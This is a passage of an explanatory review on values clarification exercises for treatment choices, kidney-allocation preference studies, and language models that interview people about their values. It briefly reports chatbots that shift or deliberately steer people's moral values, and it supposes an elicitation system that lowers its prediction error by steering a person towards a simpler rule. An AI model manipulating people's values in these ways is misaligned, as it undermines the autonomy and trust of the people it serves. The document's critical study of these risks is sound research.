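Radiotherapy scores higher overall, although he cares most about certainty and surgery does better on it. The result is also easily reversed. With weights of 60, 25 and 15, surgery would score 68.5 and radiotherapy 65.5.

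### What the trials found

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles describing trials of 43 exercises. The comparison groups received no exercise, or only information and encouragement to think about what mattered to them.

Witteman and colleagues pooled eleven trials that measured the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values. They found that the exercises reduced this share by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). About 25 people would therefore have to do an exercise for one more of them to make a choice that fits their stated values.

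In the fourteen trials with complete data on decisional conflict (how unsure, uninformed or unsupported a person feels about a decision), the exercises lowered it by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did an exercise felt less conflicted than about 58% of those who did not. On the usual questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, the effect is about 3 points when the standard deviation is 14. According to *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, people who score below 25 tend to be ready to act, and those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure, so a 3-point drop would move few people from one group to the other.

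Multicriteria decision analysis did best at helping people make choices that matched their values, but no type of exercise was clearly better than the others at reducing decisional conflict. Open discussion did not show strong results. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, it improved communication about future care but also increased distress.

In 2020, Witteman led experiments in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating the features did not by itself make their choices fit their values better, but it did help when the program also calculated and showed which operation suited each person. This suggests that seeing the result can matter more than rating the features.

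In a later review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) were less confident. They examined 50 studies of exercises that produce numerical preferences and called the evidence of effectiveness "sparse and mixed". Only three of seven controlled studies found less decisional conflict, and the three studies that used adaptive conjoint analysis found no difference. They also could not confirm that people make choices that fit them better when an exercise gives them more personal feedback.

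However, counting successful studies is a poor way to detect a small effect. A trial needs roughly 800 participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, but the studies in this review averaged 156. The pooled estimate is therefore better evidence of whether the exercises reduce decisional conflict at all. Van Til and colleagues are still right to be cautious about whether feedback is what helps, because few studies have compared exercises with and without it.

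The pooled estimates also have weaknesses. Participants often knew which group they were in, which could affect how conflicted they reported feeling. About half of the 43 trials involved real decisions, but trials of hypothetical decisions heavily influenced the main results. Many trials didn't measure what participants knew, so some people's choices may have matched values that were based on a misunderstanding of the treatments.

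### When choices fit better but people feel no clearer

In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people to imagine facing the same choice as Ana's father, between surgery and radiotherapy. All of them had, or had once had, a cancer other than lung cancer, and their average age was 63. They all read the same information about the two treatments. One group then decided without doing an exercise. Before deciding, the second group ranked six features of the treatments by importance. The third group rated 12 pairs of imaginary treatments on a nine-point scale, then saw which features had mattered most in their answers. The program did not tell them which treatment best matched their answers.

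| Average score | No exercise | Ranking | Adaptive conjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict (0–100) | 20.2 | 20.7 | 24.6 |
| Feeling clear about one's values (0–100) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.8 |
| Preferred treatment (0 = surgery, 10 = radiotherapy) | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Chance could explain the differences in the first two rows, but not the difference in treatment preference. These averages imply that the conjoint exercise moved people towards surgery, although the paper's results section at one point describes the shift as towards radiotherapy.

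The conjoint group's preferred treatments also matched their values better. Their odds of a match were about 2.4 times those of the group without an exercise, which would raise a matching rate of 50% to about 70%.

That result is less reliable than it looks, because Yılmaz and colleagues devised the measure after collecting the data and it uses only one feature per person. If the feature someone cared about most favoured surgery, a preference for surgery counted as a match. Ana's father would fail this test by choosing radiotherapy, even though his weights as a whole favour it. The top feature also came from the fitted model for the conjoint group but from a ranking for the others, where the chance of survival was skipped if it came first. Some of the improvement could therefore come from measuring patients' values better rather than from patients choosing better.

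The layout of the exercise may also help explain why participants' answers to the 12 pairs agreed with their answer to the final question. In every pair, the treatment on the left stood for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery, although neither was named, so participants were partly answering the final question each time.

Even if the improvement was real, people could have failed to notice it, because those who did no exercise already reported little conflict and a lot of clarity, which left little room for either score to improve. Yılmaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt sure of their values merely because they had just read about the options. If so, facing hard trade-offs in an exercise could make their choices fit their values better while making them feel less certain. Ana's father might start out thinking that he just wants the cancer gone, then find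 after 12 pairs that he also dreads being an invalid, which would make the decision harder even though he knew himself better.

This is a reason not to judge such tools by how clear people feel. People's ratings of their own insight were no better a guide in Morris and colleagues' studies. Added discomfort isn't evidence of insight either, since a tiring or confusing exercise could cause it. In exploratory analyses, the conjoint exercise was associated with more conflict and mental effort among people who considered themselves good with numbers, and less of both among people who did not. The exercise may therefore help some people and hinder others in ways the average doesn't show.

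Patients' later regret could help show which feelings to trust. Witteman and colleagues list findings on regret from five trials. Three found that the exercise reduced regret, and two found no difference. In one trial, the benefit appeared only a year after patients made their decision, so a survey on the day would have missed it.

### Scoring people against values the exercise may have shaped

Values congruence is the extent to which people's choices match their stated values. To measure it, researchers usually elicit each person's values, work out which option those values favour, and calculate the percentage of people whose choice matched.

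The objection is that this can be circular, because an exercise may influence the values it measures. If a person's choice then agrees with those values, that does not show that they understood what they cared about beforehand. People's medical values do seem easy to change. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of men with early-stage prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within hours, almost all of them changed which features they said were affecting their decision, although they had already discussed it with two specialists. Several trials in the 2021 review found that different exercises led people to name different features as most important, much as choosing and pricing led gamblers to favour different bets. Conversation may have similar effects, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot temporarily shifted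 people's value priorities towards personal concerns.

Some multicriteria decision analysis programs end with a message such as "your best match is" followed by a treatment. A patient who follows that recommendation will score as perfectly congruent, even if the weights are wrong. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the method's apparent advantage.

Defenders can reply that the exercise is meant to show people which option fits their values. If Ana's father didn't realise that his priorities favoured radiotherapy, telling him gives him a reason to reconsider, and he can still disagree. And if he had no settled view about how much a quick recovery was worth, the exercise should be judged on whether it informed him well and presented both treatments fairly.

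This reply answers the claim that any influence on values spoils the result. Higher congruence still isn't proof of better decisions, because an exercise with a badly chosen list of features could also raise it. Fagerlin and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people who weighed pros and cons focused on features that were easy to put into words, at the expense of features that mattered more to their long-term satisfaction. A form that covers side effects and recovery time, but not a patient's fear of the operating theatre, could have the same effect.

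Researchers can reduce the circularity in several ways:

- They can measure everyone's values with a separate questionnaire before the exercise, and repeat it some weeks later. If the choice fits the later values but not the earlier ones, the exercise has probably changed the values.
- They can fit the weights with one method and score the choice against another, such as dividing 100 points among the features.
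- They can record the preferred option before and after the exercise. Of the 11 studies in van Til and colleagues' review that assessed congruence, only two did this.
- They can ask about regret a year later, which doesn't depend on the fitted weights at all.

None of these fully solves the problem. A questionnaire given beforehand is itself a mild form of values clarification. Asking people for their values after they decide, as Yılmaz and colleagues did with the group that had no exercise, keeps the questions from influencing the decision but lets people choose values that justify it.

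### Feedback that made choices less consistent

In most of these exercises, people are told about their values. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) studied the effect of telling people that one of their survey answers looks like a mistake. The survey asked 626 people with heart failure to choose between two implanted devices and no device. In a practice question, neither device brought any benefit and both added a risk of death or complications, so "no device" was better on every listed feature.

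Even so, 54% of people picked a device. A random half of these 340 people saw a message explaining that the device would not improve their daily activities but could kill them or cause complications. They could then answer again, and 71% still picked a device. Everyone went on to eight more questions, in which devices could have benefits as well as risks.

The message did change later choices. Of the people who saw it, 73% chose "no device" at least once in those questions, compared with 58% of the others. But their choices also became about 25% less consistent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In the logistic choice model, this is equivalent to shrinking all of a person's weights by a quarter. Ana's weights of (3, 1) would become (2.25, 0.75), and her chance of taking the first flat described to her would fall from 65% to 61%.

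The message's effect on consistency differed between groups in a model that sorted people by their preferences. It made no detectable difference in the largest group, about 63% of the sample, who strongly favoured devices. A group of about 21% who worried more about risk became much less consistent, while the 16% who were most sceptical of devices became more consistent. These figures are tentative because the model estimated 99 parameters from the choices of 340 people.

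Genie and colleagues suggest that the message made some people second-guess themselves or worry about being wrong again. Some may also have had a reason for their first answer. A person with heart failure might assume that no doctor would offer a useless device, or might prefer doing something to doing nothing. Answers to the main questions support this, since people valued devices more than the listed features could explain. That preference counted as an error in the survey because none of the listed features captured it.

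This experiment did not test model feedback, because its message corrected one answer and didn't show people their fitted weights. Only people who had chosen a device in the practice question received the message. Still, the experiment shows that even accurate feedback can influence people's choices without making them more coherent. A values clarification tool that points out apparent mistakes should therefore ask for the person's reason before suggesting a correction.

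### Trials with language models

Most existing exercises use a fixed list of features. Patients could add their own in only three of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed. A language model could prompt patients to add missing features and explain the trade-offs in everyday words. Some systems conduct open-ended interviews about a person's values.

In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website for people deciding which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. They began by watching consultations at a hospital in Taiwan and interviewing staff. A social worker recalled a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The family was shocked, kept asking questions afterwards, and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then changed the decision and signed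 a new form.

One website has three chatbots. The first interviews users about their values, the second answers medical questions and the third reviews the consequences of each choice. In a comparison involving 12 participants, the chatbots significantly improved knowledge, confidence in the decision and the exploration of personal values. The study was very small, and it tested all three chatbots together, so it can't show how much the interview contributed.

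*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes workshops on a related decision, whether to accept resuscitation. Participants rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five rounds, they recorded their own decision and reasons, saw an AI agent's recommendation, and said whether they agreed with it. The agent used these responses in the next round. Recording the decision first is a useful safeguard because, at least in the first round, it captures the participant's view before the recommendation can influence it.

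The closest randomised trial of a language model used it to inform patients, not to elicit their values. *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026) assigned 125 patients to question ChatGPT about their condition before their appointment, to question it afterwards, or to receive usual care. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups, either immediately or three months later. It was low in all three, as in the lung cancer study, so there was little for ChatGPT to reduce.

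Language models could also introduce their own biases into the exercise. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes the risk that a clinical model favours aggressive treatment when the patient wants a conservative approach. With multicriteria decision analysis, Ana's father could inspect the weights and scores to see why radiotherapy ranked first. A chatbot could recommend surgery in fluent prose without giving any weight to his wish for a quick recovery, and he would have no simple way to check.

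As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial that isolates the effect of a values clarification exercise run by a language model. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* is the protocol for a related pilot trial in Hong Kong, in which a language model will help the families of nursing-home residents plan end-of-life care. Recruitment was due to begin in September 2026, with results expected two years later.

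## Moral judgments about who should receive a kidney

In research on kidney allocation, people choose which of two strangers should receive a kidney. How they later feel about the choice can't show whether it was right, whereas Ana's father was choosing a treatment for himself, so his later regret or relief could give some sign of whether he chose well. Still, kidney allocation is one of the few moral topics on which researchers have given people feedback about their own values and asked them the same question again on another day.

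There are fewer donated kidneys than patients who need them. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry and writes the allocation rules, and software already helps match donors with patients. The rules have to balance goals such as saving the most years of life and treating patients fairly, so some researchers want to learn people's moral judgments and build them into the software. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits that supporters expect: decisions that reflect the values of the people concerned, greater speed, and fewer errors caused by the limits of human thinking.

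### From two patients to a set of weights

Participants usually see two patients side by side and pick the one who should get the only available kidney. In their paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues reproduce a pair from a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 |
| Elderly dependants | 3 | 0 |
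| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

Suppose Ana takes part in a simpler version, where patients differ only in the years of life they would gain and the number of children who depend on them. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while Patient B would gain 8 years and has two. The program has used Ana's earlier answers to estimate weights of 0.1 for each year and 0.5 for each child, so a child counts as much as five years of life. A scores 20 × 0.1 = 2.0, and B scores 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. The logistic choice model converts this 0.2 gap to a 55% chance that Ana picks A. If B had a third child, the chance would fall to 43%.

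If Ana treated a child as worth ten years, she would have only a 31% chance of picking A over B, so picking A is evidence for the lower weight.

The model also predicts how often she will contradict herself. If she sees the original pair twice and has a 55% chance of picking A each time, her answers will differ about half the time. A reversal in such a close case doesn't have to mean she has changed her mind.

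### Random feedback presented as an AI's assessment

A program that has modeled Ana's moral priorities can describe them to her, and she may act on the description even if it is false. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by giving people random statements about their values and saying that an AI had produced the statements. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and revealed the deception at the end.

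In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices between two patients. One patient always had a life expectancy of 20 years and no dependants, while the other had four dependants and a life expectancy of between 1 and 19 years. Participants then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about life expectancy, or that they cared a lot about dependants. They made the same ten choices again in a new order, and neither message had a detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suspect that people had already settled on a rule, which is easy when one patient never changes. The messages were also vague, since someone can care a lot about both features.

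In the second experiment, with 322 people, the researchers this time showed the message before the choices. People first said how far they agreed with 14 statements about other features, such as race, so that the supposed AI would seem to have something to work from. The message then said that they cared *more* about one feature than the other. People then made 20 choices, each between a patient with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependants. In a third experiment, with 369 people, the researchers attributed some of the messages to a test by "expert psychologists".

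The table shows how often, on average, each group gave the kidney to the patient with the longer life expectancy.

| What people heard about themselves | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| The same, then "do you agree?" | 56% | not tested |
| AI: you care more about dependants | 40% | 42% |
| The same, then "do you agree?" | 49% | not tested |
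| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependants | not tested | 42% |

Only one message clearly changed people's choices. Participants who heard from "psychologists" that they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 20 percentage points more often than the control group (p < 0.001). This result would remain significant after correcting for the eight comparisons with control groups in these two experiments.

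The evidence about AI is weaker. In the second experiment, the two 11-point increases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056 and 0.057), even though the tests were only for a change in the expected direction. The 5-point increase in the third experiment could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Messages about dependants had no reliable effect, whoever they supposedly came from. The paper's other figures imply a standard deviation of about 36 points across individuals, so an 11-point shift is a fairly small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

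People accepted the messages more readily than they acted on them. Among those who had to say whether they agreed, about 73% of people told that they cared more about life expectancy accepted this, as did about 69% of those told that they cared more about dependants. The researchers had assigned the messages at random, so the two groups should have had similar values. Nobody can care more about each feature than about the other, so the two rates would have added up to no more than 100% if everyone had known and honestly reported their priorities. They add up to about 142%, which suggests that many people would have agreed with either message.

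People who agreed with the AI's message also tended to choose in line with it. Those who agreed that they favoured life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 69% of the time, and those who agreed that they favoured dependants chose the patient with more dependants 66% of the time. Some of this match reflects self-knowledge, because people who rejected a message mostly chose against it. But a researcher who looked only at the people who agreed might have concluded that the AI had described them well.

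### The control that feedback studies need

If Ana's choices match her fitted weights better after seeing the weights, she may have come to understand herself better or just gone along with a confident description. Comparing her with people who received no feedback can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that feedback would improve the match.

A study can separate improved self-knowledge from suggestion by giving a second group false but believable feedback, such as another participant's weights. If real feedback improves self-knowledge, people who get their own weights should become better at describing choices they made *before* the feedback than people who get a stranger's. If both groups move equally far towards the feedback they received, suggestion is enough to explain the change. The trials of values clarification lacked this control because they compared an exercise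 with no exercise or a different one.

Chan and colleagues never gave participants real feedback, so their experiments can't show how much it would help. The experiments do suggest that the source and timing of feedback matter. Participants trusted "expert psychologists" more than an AI, but the word "expert" may explain the difference, and the experiments predate ChatGPT. The messages also contained no arguments, unlike those from the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which was instructed to steer people's ratings of immoral acts.

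### How often people reverse their answers

False feedback would have less influence if people already had firm moral preferences. Boerstler and colleagues tested the firmness of these preferences by giving participants some of the same dilemmas on different days. On average, participants changed their answers to controversial dilemmas about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. But each group had fewer than 50 participants.

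Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. They planned five sessions for each participant, with up to three days between them. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight features:

- child dependants
- years of life gained
- alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- expected working hours
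- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Six of the dilemmas appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise.

The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own more common answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so 34–38% of the time, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. The highest rate, 20%, is therefore more than half the rate that guessing would produce.

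Participants changed their choices least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly split. People who considered more features also changed their choices more often, as did people who took longer to decide. The link with time is evidence that not all reversals come from people clicking without thinking.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models' predictions matched for 10,000 new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

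Next, they split participants at the median on the steadiness of their answers and again on the steadiness of their fitted models. On both measures, 147 people were in the steadier half and 153 were in the less steady half. Two smaller groups were steadier on only one measure. Half of the participants count as unstable on each measure only because the cutoff is the median.

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on some of one person's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the small networks in every group.

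Some of these errors are unavoidable because no model can predict random answers. But for the least steady group, models trained on one session became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, in three of the four sessions tested. Constant random noise would make predictions equally bad however far ahead they were, so something about these people's answers was changing. They could have been revising their views or paying less and less attention.

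### Noise, learning or a conflict of values

Suppose Ana chooses patient A for the kidney on Monday and patient B on Thursday. She may have misread a number on one day. She may have thought about it since Monday and decided that children should count for more. Or she may believe on both days that 12 extra years of life and two children's need for a parent are powerful reasons, but have no settled way to weigh them against each other.

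The interview study contains signs of the last two. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024, asking first which features of a patient should matter and then about particular pairs of patients. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the conversation, which Keswani and colleagues interpret as learning. Six were unsure of some judgments or said more information about the patients might change them. People seem to work out part of their view while answering. But the study had no comparison group, and explaining oneself to an interviewer may prompt changes that silently choosing between patients on a screen would not.

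A forced choice also hides whether a person is torn. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) warns researchers who build AI systems from people's choices to watch for this. If Ana can't decide and clicks A to get to the next screen, the program records the same answer as if she were certain. Some people might prefer to toss a coin between the patients, which could reflect a belief about fairness and not just a lack of opinion.

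Each explanation of Ana's reversal predicts something different:

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers | What Ana would do if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She reverses as often within one session as between sessions | She calls one answer a slip |
| Learning | Her answers to similar dilemmas shift in one direction and then settle | She gives a reason for the change and still accepts it weeks later |
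| Conflict of values | Reversals continue where strong reasons oppose each other | She takes a "can't decide" option, and one extra year of life for A doesn't settle it |

The large study's main findings are consistent with both explanations. People should reverse their answers more often on hard dilemmas if they are torn, but also if they have definite weights and a little noise tips close decisions. The 196 people whose answers were steadier than most tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this could be mental fatigue or the normal way in which people form a preference by making choices. They conclude that researchers can't tell which it was from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

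Each repeated dilemma appeared twice in a session, so researchers can estimate noise from how often people reversed their answers within a session. A higher rate of reversals between sessions would suggest that people had changed their views. Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, and include placebo questions like those Benjamin and colleagues used for retirement choices.

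None of these studies shows that participants became better moral judges. Chan and colleagues measured whether people followed a random description, and the other researchers measured whether people's answers were consistent. A participant who tires of comparing eight features and always picks the patient who drank less will answer very consistently, but may be taking the decision less seriously than someone who keeps struggling with the same dilemma.

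### When active questioning goes wrong

A program that chooses each question based on earlier answers is especially vulnerable to these problems. One method that Keswani and colleagues simulated selects the pair of patients for which the current model's prediction of the person's choice is least certain. A person whose weights are close to the model's would also reverse their answers most often on these pairs. If Ana's weights are 0.1 and 0.5, the method will select pairs like the original A and B, where she is almost equally likely to choose either patient.

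Keswani and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method of active questioning in simulations where people's answers varied randomly. The method tracks many possible models and how likely each one is. It learned faster than random questioning when the simulated people were only less reliable on close cases. When their weights varied from answer to answer, active questioning was better only if the variation was small.

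A lasting change of mind is a different problem. After a few answers, the simulated people sometimes simplified their rule, added features to it, or replaced it completely. When the dilemmas had few features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly from all three changes. It lost its advantage over random questioning only when people completely replaced their rule in dilemmas with many features. Suppose Ana's first ten answers imply that children hardly matter to her, and the program moves on to questions about waiting times. If she then decides that children matter a great deal, the program may take a long time to detect the change.

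The assumed form of the model can also be wrong. In the interview study, 10 of the 20 participants used cut-offs or other rules in which an extra year or an extra child does not always count the same. Suppose Ana thinks that a kidney should go only to someone who would gain at least 10 years, and that among those patients, the one with the most children should get it. Consider two of her choices:

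| Pair (years gained, children) | Her choice | What a weighted sum infers |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) or (8, 2) | (20, 0) | Two children count for less than 12 years, so one child counts for less than 6 |
| (20, 0) or (12, 1) | (12, 1) | One child counts for more than 8 years |

If longer lives count in a patient's favour, no pair of weights fits both of Ana's answers. The program will treat one answer as noise, although she followed a clear rule both times. If the program chooses its own questions, it will then ask more about whether a child is worth six years or eight, which her rule doesn't specify, and may never test the cut-off at 10. It would be wrong to report the conflict to Ana as an inconsistency for her to correct, because the error is in the program's model.

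Keswani and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which people decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests but the program assumed they used a weighted sum. At best, active questioning found the closest weighted sum, which still made many wrong predictions. When the mismatch between the assumed and actual decision processes was large, active questioning performed about as well as random questioning.

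A simple safeguard is to mix randomly chosen questions with those the program selects. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), which concerns priorities among COVID-19 patients, describes an experiment in which every participant answered both kinds. This lets researchers compare the two methods in the same person. The random questions also give a fairer test of the final model, because their selection doesn't depend on the program's assumptions.

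### What the designers decide

Ana's answers only partly determine the model that a program fits to them. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) argues that developers make three important choices before anyone votes on a dilemma: which features to include, whose votes to collect and how to frame the questions.

The kidney studies show how much depends on which patient features researchers choose to include. To keep their experiment simple, Chan and colleagues described patients by life expectancy and dependants, and made every patient 40 years old. A participant who cared only about waiting time could not have expressed that, but her answers would still have produced a percentage that seemed to show how much she cared about life expectancy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues included past violent crimes, so participants could penalise patients for having a criminal record. People may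 also take a feature being shown as a hint that it should count.

The choice of voters matters because groups disagree. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. In other research they cite, kidney specialists put patients' health first and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers. A model built from specialists' answers could therefore give dependants much less weight than one built from the public's answers.

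The way a question is framed can change what people are judging. According to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, most studies confuse means with ends when they ask which patient should go first. Ana may favour younger patients only because she wants donated organs to save as many years of life as possible. If so, a rule that favours the young is her guess about how to reach that goal, and a computer could search for a better rule. The heart-transplant researchers therefore ask people to compare the overall results of policies, and use an optimisation program to work out which patients to put first. But these comparisons would not capture Ana's view if she thinks that a patient who has waited five years has a claim to the next organ, whatever the effect on overall results.

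Designers also have to decide how to combine the judgments of people who disagree, and averaging their weights can leave a minority with less influence than its share of the voters. Suppose 70% of voters care only about life-years and 30% care only about dependants, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average weights are then 0.7 for life-years and 0.3 for dependants. When the two groups want different patients, the minority's choice gets the kidney only if the difference in dependants is more than 7/3 times the difference in life-years. If all sizes of difference are equally common, this happens in about 21% of these dilemmas. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case would raise that to 30%, but who gets the kidney would then depend on which voter was drawn.

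## Language models that interview people and describe their values

The programs in the kidney studies could learn only about features that their designers had listed. With a language model, a person can discuss their preferences in ordinary words and bring up considerations that nobody planned for. Researchers have used these models to interview people about their preferences and, more recently, to describe the results to them.

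### Five minutes on stealing bread

This line of work began with Li and colleagues, who call their method generative active task elicitation. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, interviews a person for five minutes and uses the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. The researchers gave it a topic and told it to ask whatever would reveal most beyond the answers so far. One topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They tried three kinds of question:

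- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child. One participant said yes, because the child is in need.
- Invented edge cases, such as taking bread to feed your family from a large company that wouldn't notice the loss. One participant would accept this, but not stealing to get back at the company.
- Open questions, such as how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of the theft. One participant thought stealing was wrong in general but not immoral when survival depends on it.

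Li and colleagues define the best interview as the one that minimises this sum, averaged across people:

α × cost of the interview + β × prediction error

The cost is the person's time and effort, measured for instance by the number of words they type. The prediction error is the average gap between the model's answers and the person's own on new cases. The constants α and β set how much each one matters. Suppose each minute and each percentage point of error adds 1 point, and lower scores are better. A five-minute interview that leaves a 20% error scores 25, and a fifteen-minute one that leaves 15% scores 30, so the shorter one is better. If each percentage point of error adds 3 points instead, the longer one is better, with a score of 60 compared with 65.

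The researchers recruited 388 people across three topics, 121 of them for the topic about bread. Each person had up to five minutes, so the researchers could compare methods that took roughly the same amount of time. About 30 people answered each kind of question, and another 30 wrote a paragraph explaining their views. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. For each case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes, and its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer.

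In the bread study, all three kinds of interview led to significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person. It is less clear whether the interviews worked better than having participants write a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than paragraphs on every topic, but the bread study was too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

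GPT-4 was not especially good at choosing informative questions. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had a language model list ten features that might matter and a statistical program pick the comparison with the highest expected information gain, which the language model then put into words. This method predicted people's preferences among news articles more accurately than interviews run by a language model alone did. Handa and colleagues did not test it on moral questions.

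### Predicting a person and improving her

The formula doesn't count any benefit to the person, so an interview could score perfectly even if Ana learned nothing from it. It also assumes her views are fixed. If the questions can change them, a system could reduce its errors by making her easier to predict, for example by steering her from six considerations about theft to one simple rule.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this danger. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and they saw no shift between the two.

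This is some evidence against large changes in one direction, but it doesn't show that individuals kept their views. If the questions convinced five people that hunger excuses theft and five others that it doesn't, the shares would stay the same. On any single bread case, chance could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between the 91 people interviewed and the 30 who wrote. The writers had also just spent several minutes thinking about theft, so any effect of reflection would appear in both groups.

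Participants also rated how much the process had raised issues they hadn't considered. Interviews about bread and the rules of valid email addresses scored higher than those about news articles, probably because the first two topics have more surprising edge cases. These ratings measure only how new the issues felt. Considering something new is a plausible first step towards a better judgment, but someone can do so without changing her mind or having any reason to.

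The people who wrote paragraphs provide better evidence of a gain in self-knowledge. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their views, first after writing and again after judging the test cases. The average fell from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread and from 5.3 to 3.9 for news articles. People learned that they had left things out when they judged concrete cases, without seeing any model of themselves.

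### Talking about what respect means

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, wanted the conversation to help people form their preferences as well as report them. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge a simple computer game in which four figures each own an orchard. A blue figure earns points by picking apples, and participants had to decide whether it was behaving respectfully. The session used GPT-3.5 and went as follows:

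1. The participant watched a few episodes, chosen to differ from one another, and explained whether the blue figure had been respectful in each.
2. The language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant said whether each feature mattered and why. Anyone whose view had changed could go through the episodes again.
4. The model picked the episode it was least sure how to label and asked about it.

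The model then read the whole conversation and labelled new episodes as respectful or not. Blair and colleagues call the result a verbal reward model, because a reward model in AI training is a program that scores behaviour. They found the episode for step 4 by computing uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two labels. An episode rated 90% respectful and 10% disrespectful scores 0.2, and one rated 55% and 45% scores 0.9.

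After a reflective dialogue with each participant, the model agreed with participants' own labels 68% of the time, adjusted for one label being more common. A version that read participants' explanations but had no reflective dialogue agreed 59% of the time. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and agreement was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's own answers did better in that study, reaching 79%.

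Participants disagreed a great deal about respect. They used 12 different features between them, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only about whether the figures stayed in their own orchards, while others used up to seven features. A network trained on everyone's combined answers did no better than guessing.

Some participants seem to have changed their minds during the session. Seven of the 21 repeated the first stage, and several said in interviews that an unexpected episode or a suggested feature had made them revise their idea of respect. Some participants in the car study also described adding new factors when the first ones were tied, while others kept the same rules throughout.

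Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences, but the gain in accuracy has at least two other possible explanations. A longer conversation contains more information, even if the person never reconsiders anything. People may also have adopted features the model suggested, which it could then apply easily. In addition, participants labelled the test episodes after the dialogue, so if the dialogue had changed someone's idea of respect, the version of the model that wasn't given the dialogue would have been relying on outdated views. Having people label some of the same episodes before the session would have shown how much their judgments changed, though not whether the new idea of respect was better.

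### Voting on which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked participants what counts as an improvement. They wanted to collect values that AI systems could be trained to follow. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who refuses to do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

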